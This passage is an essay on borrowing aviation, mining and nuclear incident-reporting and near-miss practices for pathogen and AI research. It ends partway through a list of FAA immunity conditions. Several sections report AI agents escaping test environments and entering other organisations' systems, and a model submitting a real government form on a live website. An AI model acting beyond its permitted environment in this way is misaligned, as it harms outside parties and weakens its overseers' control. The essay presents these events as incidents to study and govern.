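# Lessons from industrial safety for high-consequence research: incident reporting, near-miss data and public oversight

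## The argument for copying industrial safety, and the terms it uses

Industrial safety means preventing accidents in work that can injure or kill people, such as flying airliners or running chemical plants. Over several decades, airlines and chemical companies came to rely on similar practices, often because the law required them. Employees report mistakes and close calls. Specialist bodies outside the company investigate crashes and explosions. Regulators, legislators and sometimes neighbours look into operations whether or not the operator wants them to. Flying and chemical manufacture also became much safer over that time. Can the same practices make research safer when it carries a risk of disaster? Work with dangerous pathogens carries that risk, and developing the most capable AI models may too.

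The idea was proposed for laboratories before it was proposed for AI. In *Biological Laboratories* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and health care and used them to design one for American laboratories. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, asked for a national database of laboratory incidents modelled on the one in US aviation. Their firm had assessed the risks of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and had found too little data on laboratory mistakes to estimate the absolute risk.

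James Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, proposes a body in which AI companies, regulators and academics would pool safety data, as US airlines do. The issue became urgent in 2026, when AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) from several developers escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now largely decide for themselves what to report about such events and when.

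### Accident, incident, near miss and precursor

In a hypothetical case, two airliners are flying near a busy airport. A controller tells one crew to hold its height, but another radio call drowns out part of the message and the crew descends towards the other aircraft. The pilots see it in time to turn away, and nobody is hurt, but the two aircraft pass too close to each other.

If they had collided, the event would have been an **accident**, meaning an unintended event that causes death, serious injury, major damage or the release of a hazard. Aviation authorities use a more detailed definition. Under Britain's official *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), an event is an accident only if someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An injury that requires more than 48 hours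 in hospital counts as serious, but a simple finger fracture does not.

Since the aircraft missed each other, the event was a **near miss**, an unintended event that could have caused an accident but did not. A near collision like this one, which requires an avoiding manoeuvre, is the first example on the British list of "serious incidents". An accident and a serious incident differ only in the result, according to *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, a summary of the international scheme by LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation.

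**Incident** is a wider word. It covers any unintended event relevant to safety, harmful or not, such as a collision, a near collision, or a garbled message that a crew queries before acting on it. Definitions vary, which complicates comparing laws and counting reports. GAO reserves "incident" for events that could have done serious harm but did not, and places them in a pyramid between accidents, which are rarer, and hazards, which are more common. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harmful events and near misses as incidents. They call the earlier stages a "hazard", which is a condition inside a system, and a "situation", which arises once that condition meets the outside world.

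A **precursor** is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident. The overlapping radio calls in the example are a precursor, and ambiguous wording might be another. A precursor can persist for years without producing even a near miss. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes one in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call blocked the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he flew through a corner of airspace that he had no permission to enter. Nothing dramatic followed, but he reported it to a confidential scheme run by NASA because the same confusion could recur in worse circumstances.

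### The same words in a laboratory and in AI development

The matching case in a pathogen laboratory is a researcher who finishes work with a dangerous virus and finds a tear in the outer glove but not the inner one. The researcher disinfects and tells the safety officer, and no illness follows. This fits Ritterson and Casagrande's proposed definition of a laboratory near miss, which is an event that called for a response but led to no infection or other consequence. The accident would have been an infection or the escape of the virus from the building. Precursors might include a sharp edge inside the work cabinet or a brittle batch of gloves.

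Pilots know within seconds whether they have had an accident, but a laboratory may have to wait out the disease's incubation period. Ritterson and Casagrande point out that a worker who reports a possible exposure immediately and follows the isolation rules is much less likely to infect anyone else. Reporting a torn glove promptly therefore helps to contain that incident as well as prevent the next one.

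The AI case is a model under test that acts outside its permitted environment and does no harm. One such case became public in October 2026. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), had assigned a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government website and submitted it there. The government processed none of the submissions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of this and similar cases to be minimal (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). The obvious precursors are a practice page that could fail and a test environment with an open route to the live internet.

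Whether this was a near miss depends on the definition. The US government's is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, its agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cyber defence. ("Super intelligence" is the present administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromise the limits that the operator set on the task or on human oversight. The event need not harm an outsider. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

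The three agencies draw the line at loss of control, so by their standard the stray forms look like a full control incident, as Hoefer notes, even though they hurt nobody. Aviation draws the line at harm. On a harm-based definition the episode was certainly an incident, but it was a near miss only if the same failure could have caused an accident. Observers can reasonably disagree about that, because it isn't obvious what accident a misfiled form could lead to, as it is with two aircraft on crossing paths.

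### Harm to workers and harm to the public

High-consequence research is research in which one accident could harm many people outside the laboratory or company. Ritterson and Casagrande say a serious laboratory accident with a pathogen is extremely unlikely under present precautions, but could start a global outbreak and kill more people than all aviation and industrial accidents combined.

Most harm in laboratories so far has been on a smaller scale, to the people who work there. GAO cites two American microbiologists who died in 2000 after catching *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, at work. Investigators then found 14 earlier laboratory infections with it that nobody had reported, eight of them fatal. GAO also cites data in which injury and illness rates were lower in US biological laboratories than in industry in general. Such rates reflect the danger to staff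 but are a poor guide to the chance of an outbreak, because an event that happens once in decades, or has never happened, hardly affects them. The chemical industry distinguishes personal safety, which means preventing individual injuries such as falls, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases from the plant.

In a laboratory the two kinds of harm are often stages of one event, since a virus can reach the public through an infected worker. In AI development they are almost entirely separate. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they harmed that company but put none of OpenAI's own engineers in physical danger. This separation also removes one motive for reporting. A technician with a torn glove has a personal reason to speak up, because medical care may depend on it, but an engineer who finds something odd in a test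 log does not.

### Reporting, investigation and oversight

People who recommend "learning from aviation" often run together three practices that different people carry out for different purposes.

*Reporting* is when insiders describe what happened. After the near collision, a pilot or controller might do this because a rule requires it or because they think others should know. An independent *investigation* is an inquiry by a body that neither ran the operation nor regulates it, and that does not assign legal blame. Investigators can find out what the reporter could not have known, such as the full radio recording or the controller's workload that evening. *Public oversight* is scrutiny that the operator cannot refuse. A regulator can inspect the airline and order it to change its procedures, a legislature can call its managers to testify, and the public can read whatever the law requires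 the company to disclose.

A country can have any one of these without the others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that collecting AI incident reports does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk; somebody has to work out the causes. In 2026 the Linux Foundation, a body that supports open-source software, proposed an exchange for AI security findings. Accascina objects that participating organisations would run it and governments could attend only as observers without control. The exchange would therefore provide reporting with very little public oversight.

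The practices can also conflict. Wei and Heim distinguish two goals for a reporting system: learning how to prevent future events and holding someone accountable for past ones. Few systems serve both, because the goals tend to require opposite designs. Many pilots would not voluntarily report their own mistakes if the reports went straight to the agency that can fine them. US aviation therefore divides the work. NASA receives the confidential reports, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates but has no regulatory power, and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, argues that this separation is essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

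### The argument, premise by premise

Its advocates seldom write the case for copying out in full. Put plainly, it runs as follows.

1. Accidents in aviation and the chemical industry fell a great deal while these practices spread.
2. Near misses carry information about disasters, because some of the same failures lead to both.
3. People report mistakes and close calls when the rules protect them from punishment, and many stay silent when the rules do not.
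4. Outsiders must be able to look, because operators left to themselves overlook or conceal part of what goes wrong.
5. Reporting, independent investigation and public oversight caused much of the fall in accidents.
6. Pathogen research and AI research resemble these industries closely enough for the same practices to work there.

If all of this holds, laboratories and AI developers that adopt the practices should have fewer accidents, including the worst ones.

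Everything on the list is a factual claim except the resemblance between research and industry. The fall in accidents can be measured by counting them. Ritterson and Casagrande, for instance, put the airline accident rate at about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Whether the practices caused much of the fall depends on what would have happened without them, and accident counts alone cannot settle that. Ritterson and Casagrande write only that reporting "correlates with" the decline.

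The argument for studying near misses is that serious accidents are rare results of common mistakes, so people who study the common mistakes can remove them before they combine. Ritterson and Casagrande cite an airliner that crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided crashing in the same way. That other airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not spread through the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies, treating near misses there as early warnings.

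GAO calls freedom from fear of punishment a basic requirement of an effective reporting system. Calls for outside scrutiny are clearest in the AI debate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the developers' own announcements. GovAI wants independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases. It also wants trials of safe harbour, a legal promise to limit how authorities may use a report against whoever made it.

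Facts can inform whether research is enough like industry to copy its safety practices, but someone still has to judge which similarities matter and how close they must be. GAO readily accepts the comparison, arguing that industries differ vastly but that their risks all come from people, technology and surroundings. Ritterson and Casagrande concede that aviation and nuclear power have had decades longer to practise and that a few giant organisations dominate them. They reply that government and a handful of companies also account for most research on dangerous pathogens.

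Even people sympathetic to the idea have greater doubts about applying it to AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents civil aviation as a useful model but calls the analogy imperfect, since AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. Wei and Heim find it unclear whether the aviation reporting model suits AI, because competition discourages developers from sharing information, the harms spread across many sectors, and the labour unions that help run some of the aviation programmes barely exist in AI companies.

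This last premise also combines several judgements, because the likeness has to hold separately for each part of the mechanism. Common laboratory slips might share causes with the worst laboratory accidents while small AI failures share none with the worst AI accidents, or the reverse. The likeness might also fail for the protection given to those who report. A pilot who reports an honest mistake mainly fears the regulator, which can promise not to punish. An AI company may be more afraid of a competitor or, as Hoefer suggests, of a plaintiff who wants to prove what it knew and when, and a regulator's promise would bind neither of them.

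## What near misses can and cannot show about disasters

The case for copying industrial safety assumes that near misses provide information about disasters. Safety specialists have disputed this since the 1930s, and most of their evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, where a fatal accident usually kills one person. The evidence supports learning from some near misses but gives little reason to trust a simple count of them.

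### Heinrich's triangle

The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of every 330 mishaps, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers have long drawn these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

People draw two claims from the triangle. The first is that the ratio is stable, so a company can judge its risk of a serious injury by counting slips and scratches. The second is that events at every level share causes, so removing the causes of the slips also prevents serious injuries. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an office might record 500 paper cuts for every electric shock, year after year, but preventing the paper cuts would not prevent the shocks.

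The origin of Heinrich's ratio is poorly documented. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) reports that a search for the original data found nothing. Even the fifth edition's co-authors had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich's wording also changed without explanation. In the first edition all 330 mishaps had the same cause, in the second they were merely similar, and by the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, attributed the ratio to a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele estimates that over 4,500 of those would have had to be files on mishaps that hurt nobody, which companies rarely kept.

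The "major injuries" at the top of Heinrich's triangle were also mostly less serious than the term suggests. He counted any case that went to an insurer or a state compensation office, and he noted that most were not deaths or even fractures. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports that most countries' accident statistics form some kind of pyramid, but that only confirms that mild accidents are more common than severe ones.

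Manuele objects even more strongly to the idea of shared causes, arguing that many serious injuries are one-off events with complicated causes and that similar events seldom appear earlier in the records. A builder who steps back into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor does not have the ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt that Heinrich's ratio implies. Manuele also cites American insurance data from 1999 to 2003, in which claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. If small and large injuries had the same causes, the two should have fallen by similar amounts. But insurance totals mix unrelated hazards, so they cannot show whether small and large events of the same kind share causes.

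Researchers who directly compared the causes of fatal and nonfatal accidents found differences. Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1992), in *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents*, examined the sites of 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the others in type and contributing factors. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, tabulated the causes of deaths and injuries in US mines from 2000 to 2012. Handling materials accounted for a third of the injuries that led to lost working time but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, accounted for 29% of deaths but 10% of those injuries.

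Bellamy's study of 23,000 serious incidents may reconcile the two sides. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bellamy found frequent minor events provide information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. A stumble on a low step may help explain fatal falls, but it won't help explain explosions. The investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery likewise concluded that injury rates do not effectively predict a plant's risk of catastrophe.

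### Incident counts at airlines and mines

Researchers can test the value of counting small events, without knowing any causes, by checking whether organisations that have more of them also have more deaths. Two such tests, one on American airlines and one on American mines, gave opposite results.

Barnett (1997), in *World Aviation Safety Data*, compared incident rates at major US airlines with the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. This death risk is calculated by adding up the share of passengers killed in each crash and dividing by the number of flights. A crash that kills a fifth of its passengers adds 0.2 to the total. Airlines with higher incident rates had slightly lower death risk. The correlation was −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. When Barnett removed minor events from the incident count, the correlation became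 more negative.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 27,000 mines. They used each mine's near misses and injuries in one year to predict whether anyone would die there the next year. Each additional near miss raised the odds of a death by 8%, and each permanently disabling injury multiplied them by 6.6. Much of this was due to size, since larger mines have more near misses, injuries and deaths. After adjusting for hours worked and for the other kinds of event, they found that a near miss raised the odds by 2% and a disabling injury by 37%. Less severe injuries no longer predicted deaths. Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between events of different severity, and whether their results formed a triangle depended on how they defined severity.

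| | Airlines: Barnett | Mines: Yorio and Moore |
|---|---|---|
| Units compared | Major US airlines | 27,446 US mines |
| Period | January 1990 to March 1996 | 2000 to 2012 |
| Lesser events | Incidents and non-fatal accidents per 100,000 departures | Near misses and injuries at each mine in one year |
| Outcome | Passenger death risk per flight, same period | At least one death at the mine in the following year |
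| Result | Correlations from −0.10 (incidents only) to −0.34 (serious accidents only) | Odds of a death 2% higher per near miss, after adjustment |

The airline result is weaker evidence than it looks because fatal crashes were rare. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang counted 15 accidents with passenger deaths at the main domestic airlines over ten years. USAir had more than half of the weighted total. If all the airlines had been equally safe, one of them would still have had a share that large by chance about one time in nine. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'.

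If the differences in death risk were mostly luck, no safety measure could have tracked them closely. With ten airlines, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The correlations therefore show that incident counts were no use for ranking these airlines, but not that incidents are uninformative, still less that they make an airline safer. Barnett and Wang say that safety professionals must learn what they can from every incident.

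Reporting habits probably explain part of the contrast with mining. An incident rate depends on both how much goes wrong and how much of it people report, so an airline that reports conscientiously can look dangerous. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

A second mining study offers more direct evidence of this effect. Yorio and colleagues analysed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death, while injuries did not rise significantly. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries should have risen too. More likely, the death made people more willing to report. Near misses also predicted deaths in this study, with each one associated with 3% higher odds, but disabling injuries no longer did. Because the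 two studies' samples overlap, the second does not independently confirm that near misses predict deaths.

The mining and airline data also cover different kinds of events. US law requires mines to report certain events even if nobody is hurt, such as fires, hoist failures and unplanned roof falls. Moore and colleagues show that roof falls make up 73% of the near misses in the mining data. A roof fall is hard to hide and could easily kill anyone underneath. The airline tallies included injuries from turbulence and accidents at the gate, which have little to do with crashes. These events cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation became more negative when Barnett excluded them.

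The unit of analysis also matters. A mine is a single site, and its rock may stay dangerous year after year, whereas an airline flies many aircraft to many places. The mining researchers, Yorio and Moore, also had far more deaths to work with. Their data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year, enough to detect a small effect.

The mining studies are not a guide to disasters. Most of the deaths happened one at a time, and the researchers counted the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, the same way as a fall that killed one person. The fact that near misses predicted deaths also doesn't show that fixing them would have prevented the deaths, since both might result from bad ground or bad management.

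### What an accident-free record can prove

Disasters are too rare for studies of this kind. An organisation that has never had one can reason only from its clean record and its near misses. Simple mathematics shows how much it can infer from each.

Suppose that every operation has the same small chance *q* of ending in an accident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* operations without an accident is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

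(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound because any higher accident rate would produce a record with no accidents less than 5% of the time.

A hypothetical depot has filled 10,000 road tankers with a toxic liquid without a release. The 95% upper confidence bound on its release rate is 3 in 10,000, or one release in about 3,300 fillings. The true rate may be far lower, but this record can't show that. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the depot would need 3 million fillings without a release, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 fillings a year.

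Precursors seem to offer a quicker way to estimate how often accidents happen. If a precursor occurs at rate *r* and becomes an accident with probability *p*, accidents along that path occur at rate *r* × *p*. Suppose the depot's automatic cut-off has failed 50 times in 10,000 fillings, and each time either the operator closed the valve by hand or an emergency drain caught the overflow. Then *r* is 50/10,000, or 0.005 per filling.

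The expected rate of releases now depends on *p*, which nobody has observed. The depot should expect a release every 2 million fillings if *p* is 1 in 10,000, but every 20,000 if *p* is 1 in 100. The record is only weak evidence for the lower value, because 50 cut-off failures would pass without a release 99.5% of the time if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and 60% of the time if it is 1 in 100.

Applying the 3/*n* rule to the precursors does not help either. After 50 precursors without a release, *p* could be as high as 3/50. Multiplying that by *r* gives 0.005 × 0.06 = 0.0003, the same 3/10,000 as the depot's clean record gave. The number of precursors, *k*, always cancels out, because (*k*/*n*) × (3/*k*) = 3/*n*. A count of near misses therefore cannot lower the bound unless other evidence narrows down *p*.

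Looking at each barrier separately can provide such evidence. Suppose the depot's reports show that the operator missed 5 of the 50 overflows, leaving only the drain to contain them, and that the drain fails in 1 of every 100 tests. Then *p* is 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. The depot can estimate, without having had an accident, that a release will occur about once every 200,000 fillings.

The multiplication assumes that the two barriers fail independently. If the power cuts that distract the operator also stop the drain's pump, the drain may fail one time in ten when it is needed. *p* would then be 1 in 100, and the expected frequency of releases would be ten times as high.

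### How nuclear regulators estimate the missing probability

US nuclear regulators do this kind of calculation for real power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse precursors as rigorously as hypothetical accidents.

The programme has unusually complete data for a near-miss system. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, notes that the law requires plants to report certain failures and deviations, that government inspectors work permanently on site, and that penalties for concealment are severe. He calls compliance "virtually absolute".

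The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency assesses events that could have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail. Reviewers first discard about 85% of the event reports as unimportant. For those that need detailed study, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant involved, which maps the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. The analyst changes the model to match what actually failed, then calculates the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. The calculation allows for repairs that the crew could realistically have made in time.

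That chance is the event's *p*. If a fault went unnoticed while the reactor ran normally, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

In 2002, for example, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have cracked nozzles and a damaged lid on its reactor vessel. Debris might also have clogged part of its emergency cooling system. No core damage occurred, but the analysts estimated that these problems added 6 in 1,000 to its probability. At the Catawba plant in 1996, a short circuit during a storm cut off outside power, and a breaker failure then kept one of the emergency generators disconnected for nearly two and a half hours. The analysts' estimate for that event was 2 in 1,000.

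Near misses differ widely in risk, which a count alone does not show. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Their average risk was almost 70 times that of the other 72.

The number of near misses recorded each year can rise while the estimated risk falls. Sattison reports 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979, from which analysts estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58, about twice as many a year, but the estimated rate of core damage was 14 times lower. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer linked failures. The agency later changed its models and selection rules so often that he advises against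 reading long-term trends into the reports.

The programme's *p* is still the output of a model. Most of the plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. An accident path nobody has thought of gets no probability. The method therefore suits a technology whose parts have long failure records and whose engineers broadly agree on how the worst accidents would unfold. Without such records and agreement, an analyst could still fill in the equations, but the answer would be mostly guesswork.

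### How near misses come to look like proof of safety

Near misses can also mislead the people who live through them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. Every participant read about the same questionable decisions, but in one version the mission went smoothly, in another a design flaw caused trouble and the spacecraft survived only by luck, and in a third the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and more highly than the one whose spacecraft was lost.

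In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might be coming. All of them had the same figures for the chance of damage, but those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed found those odds less risky and were more willing to drive.

Surviving a storm can be genuine evidence that storms are not very dangerous, if nobody knows the odds. It is weak evidence, though. Even after five safe passages in a row, the 95% upper bound on the chance of damage is 45%. (The exact formula gives this figure, since 3/*n* is too rough when *n* is small.)

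In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss made clear how close it had come to causing damage. A report that records only "no damage" may therefore make readers complacent.

The best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the two rubber rings meant to seal it. Engineers had found damage to a ring of this kind as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

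In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected the rings to be damaged at all. When some damage appeared, engineers at NASA and the rocket's manufacturer analysed it and concluded that the joint would still hold, partly because a second ring backed up the first. The next flight came back safely, so they came to treat that amount of damage as normal, and slightly worse damage later seemed only a little beyond that.

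Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, the people involved came to accept more and more risk by following NASA's procedures for accepting it, not by knowingly gambling or breaking rules.

Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's final launch in 1986. With that record, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a crew on any one flight is nearly 12%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

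### What makes a near miss informative

On the night before the launch, the manufacturer's engineers argued that cold weather would stiffen the rings and weaken the seal. The discussion of past flights focused on those with damaged rings. Some of these were in warm weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. The near misses became informative only when the commission later compared them with the flights that had no damage. Rings had suffered heat damage on only three of about twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, but on all four of the colder ones.

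For the same reason, reports should record which barriers held. The tanker depot could estimate *p* because its reports recorded whether the operator or the drain had prevented each release. It would have learned nothing about *p* from a log that read only "50 cut-off failures, no release". A report of an aviation near miss should likewise record whether a warning system alerted the pilots or one of them happened to look out of the window.

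Two reports that look minor separately can be important when read together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of an emergency generator that fails its monthly test, and may therefore have been useless for the whole month. If another generator was out for maintenance on five of those days, the plant may have had neither on those days. Analysts search up to a year of a plant's other reports for overlaps like this. They can still miss some, because plants often do not have to report the failure of one unit when there is a spare.

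Near misses are most informative when they lie on a known path to disaster and the report records which barriers failed and which held. Even Manuele accepts that frequent accidents can warn of severe ones where a lot of energy is involved, as with heavy vehicles or electrical contact. A torn glove in a pathogen laboratory is also informative if the report records what was on the glove and whether the inner one was intact. Sprained ankles on the laboratory stairs are not on a known path to disaster, however many the staff report.

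Some near misses fit no known path to an accident, so they cannot be used to estimate a probability. They still deserve investigation, because one of them may be the first sign of a kind of accident nobody had imagined. According to Sattison, the nuclear programme's reports in the 1990s had a separate category for such cases, called "interesting" events, which usually were not precursors but showed unusual ways in which a plant's cooling could fail.

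## Confidential reporting without punishment in aviation

Analysts can learn from a near miss only if someone reports it, and the person who knows most about it is often the one who made the mistake. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent reports of near misses to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cannot fine them or suspend their licences. The arrangement followed a crash in 1974 and a failed first attempt by the FAA to collect the reports itself.

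### A warning that reached only one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. After a controller cleared the crew for the approach, they descended to 1,800 feet while still about 40 miles out, too low for the hills ahead. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* reports that the aircraft hit the ground about 25 miles from the airport and that all 92 people aboard died.

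The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the crew had misunderstood the clearance. According to its findings, as republished by the FAA (2022), the crew assumed that a controller would not clear them for an approach until they were past all obstructions. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one stretch of the approach, but he decided, without asking the controller, that it did not apply because the aircraft was not on that stretch.

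Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at night, narrowly missed the same mountain and discovered the error only after landing. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that the pilots told United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its own pilots. No channel existed for warning pilots at other airlines. United had also told the FAA that the wording of clearances confused its crews. In the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's article *Safety through confidentiality*, Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, recalls that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

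The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, except for crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. By Connell's account, it had received no reports after six months. The main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. The FAA seems to have accepted this within four months of the launch, because in August 1975 it signed the agreement that brought in NASA.

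NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Billings, Lauber and colleagues counted 1,464 reports in the first three months (*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, 1976). Reporters gave their names in more than 99% of the relevant reports.

This is good evidence that people's willingness to report depends on trust in whoever receives the reports, as well as on a promise of protection. The FAA had offered protection from discipline both times, and the main change was who received the reports. NASA also promoted the system and set up an advisory group from across the industry, which must have helped. But publicity alone is unlikely to explain a jump from no reports to more than a hundred a week.

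### From the cockpit to the database

In April 2024, an airline pilot was landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when the collision-avoidance system alerted the pilot to a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and the controllers had not mentioned it. The pilot landed normally, then sent NASA a report asking for better separation between airliners and the helicopters flying along the river. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reproduces the report.

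Pilots file reports on paper or online, and many airlines forward copies of reports from their own staff. The form has an identification strip with the reporter's details. Staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name attached. The FAA gets a copy in both cases.

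At least two analysts read each of the other reports. NASA's analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. An analyst can telephone the reporter if an account is unclear. This is a practical advantage of *confidential* reporting, in which the receiver knows who reported but removes the reporter's identity before sharing anything. Follow-up questions are impossible in *anonymous* reporting because nobody knows who made the report.

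NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies, and often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, nobody has breached a reporter's confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

If the hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert message to the FAA and others who might be able to fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. Expert reviewers also choose about 7% of reports for a public database. NASA prints extracts in a monthly bulletin, partly to show people who file reports that somebody reads what they send. Railways and hospitals have since adopted the model.

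NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2016) reports that NASA issued 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and received 939 responses. Recipients had acted or started to act because of the alert in 32% of the responses, had begun to act before it arrived in another 15%, and disputed the facts in 22%. About one response reported new action for every seven alerts sent, though some recipients who never replied may also have acted.

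NASA issued one alert after pilots reported blinding glare from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. The information reached the California Energy Commission, and the plant eventually turned its idle mirrors another way. AOPA notes that complaints subsided.

AOPA also credits reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight, and with helping to change the wording that misled the TWA crew. When controllers clear pilots for an approach, they now tell them what altitude to maintain. How much the reports contributed to the new wording is uncertain, because the crash had already exposed the problem.

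### What the FAA promises

The protection has two parts, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written when he directed the system.

Under use immunity, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This has been a federal regulation since 1979.

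Transactional immunity limits the penalty if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below the assigned height and reports it to NASA, but a controller has also noticed. The FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, however, if the FAA's four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
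2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
3. The FAA has not found the person to have broken its rules in the previous five years.
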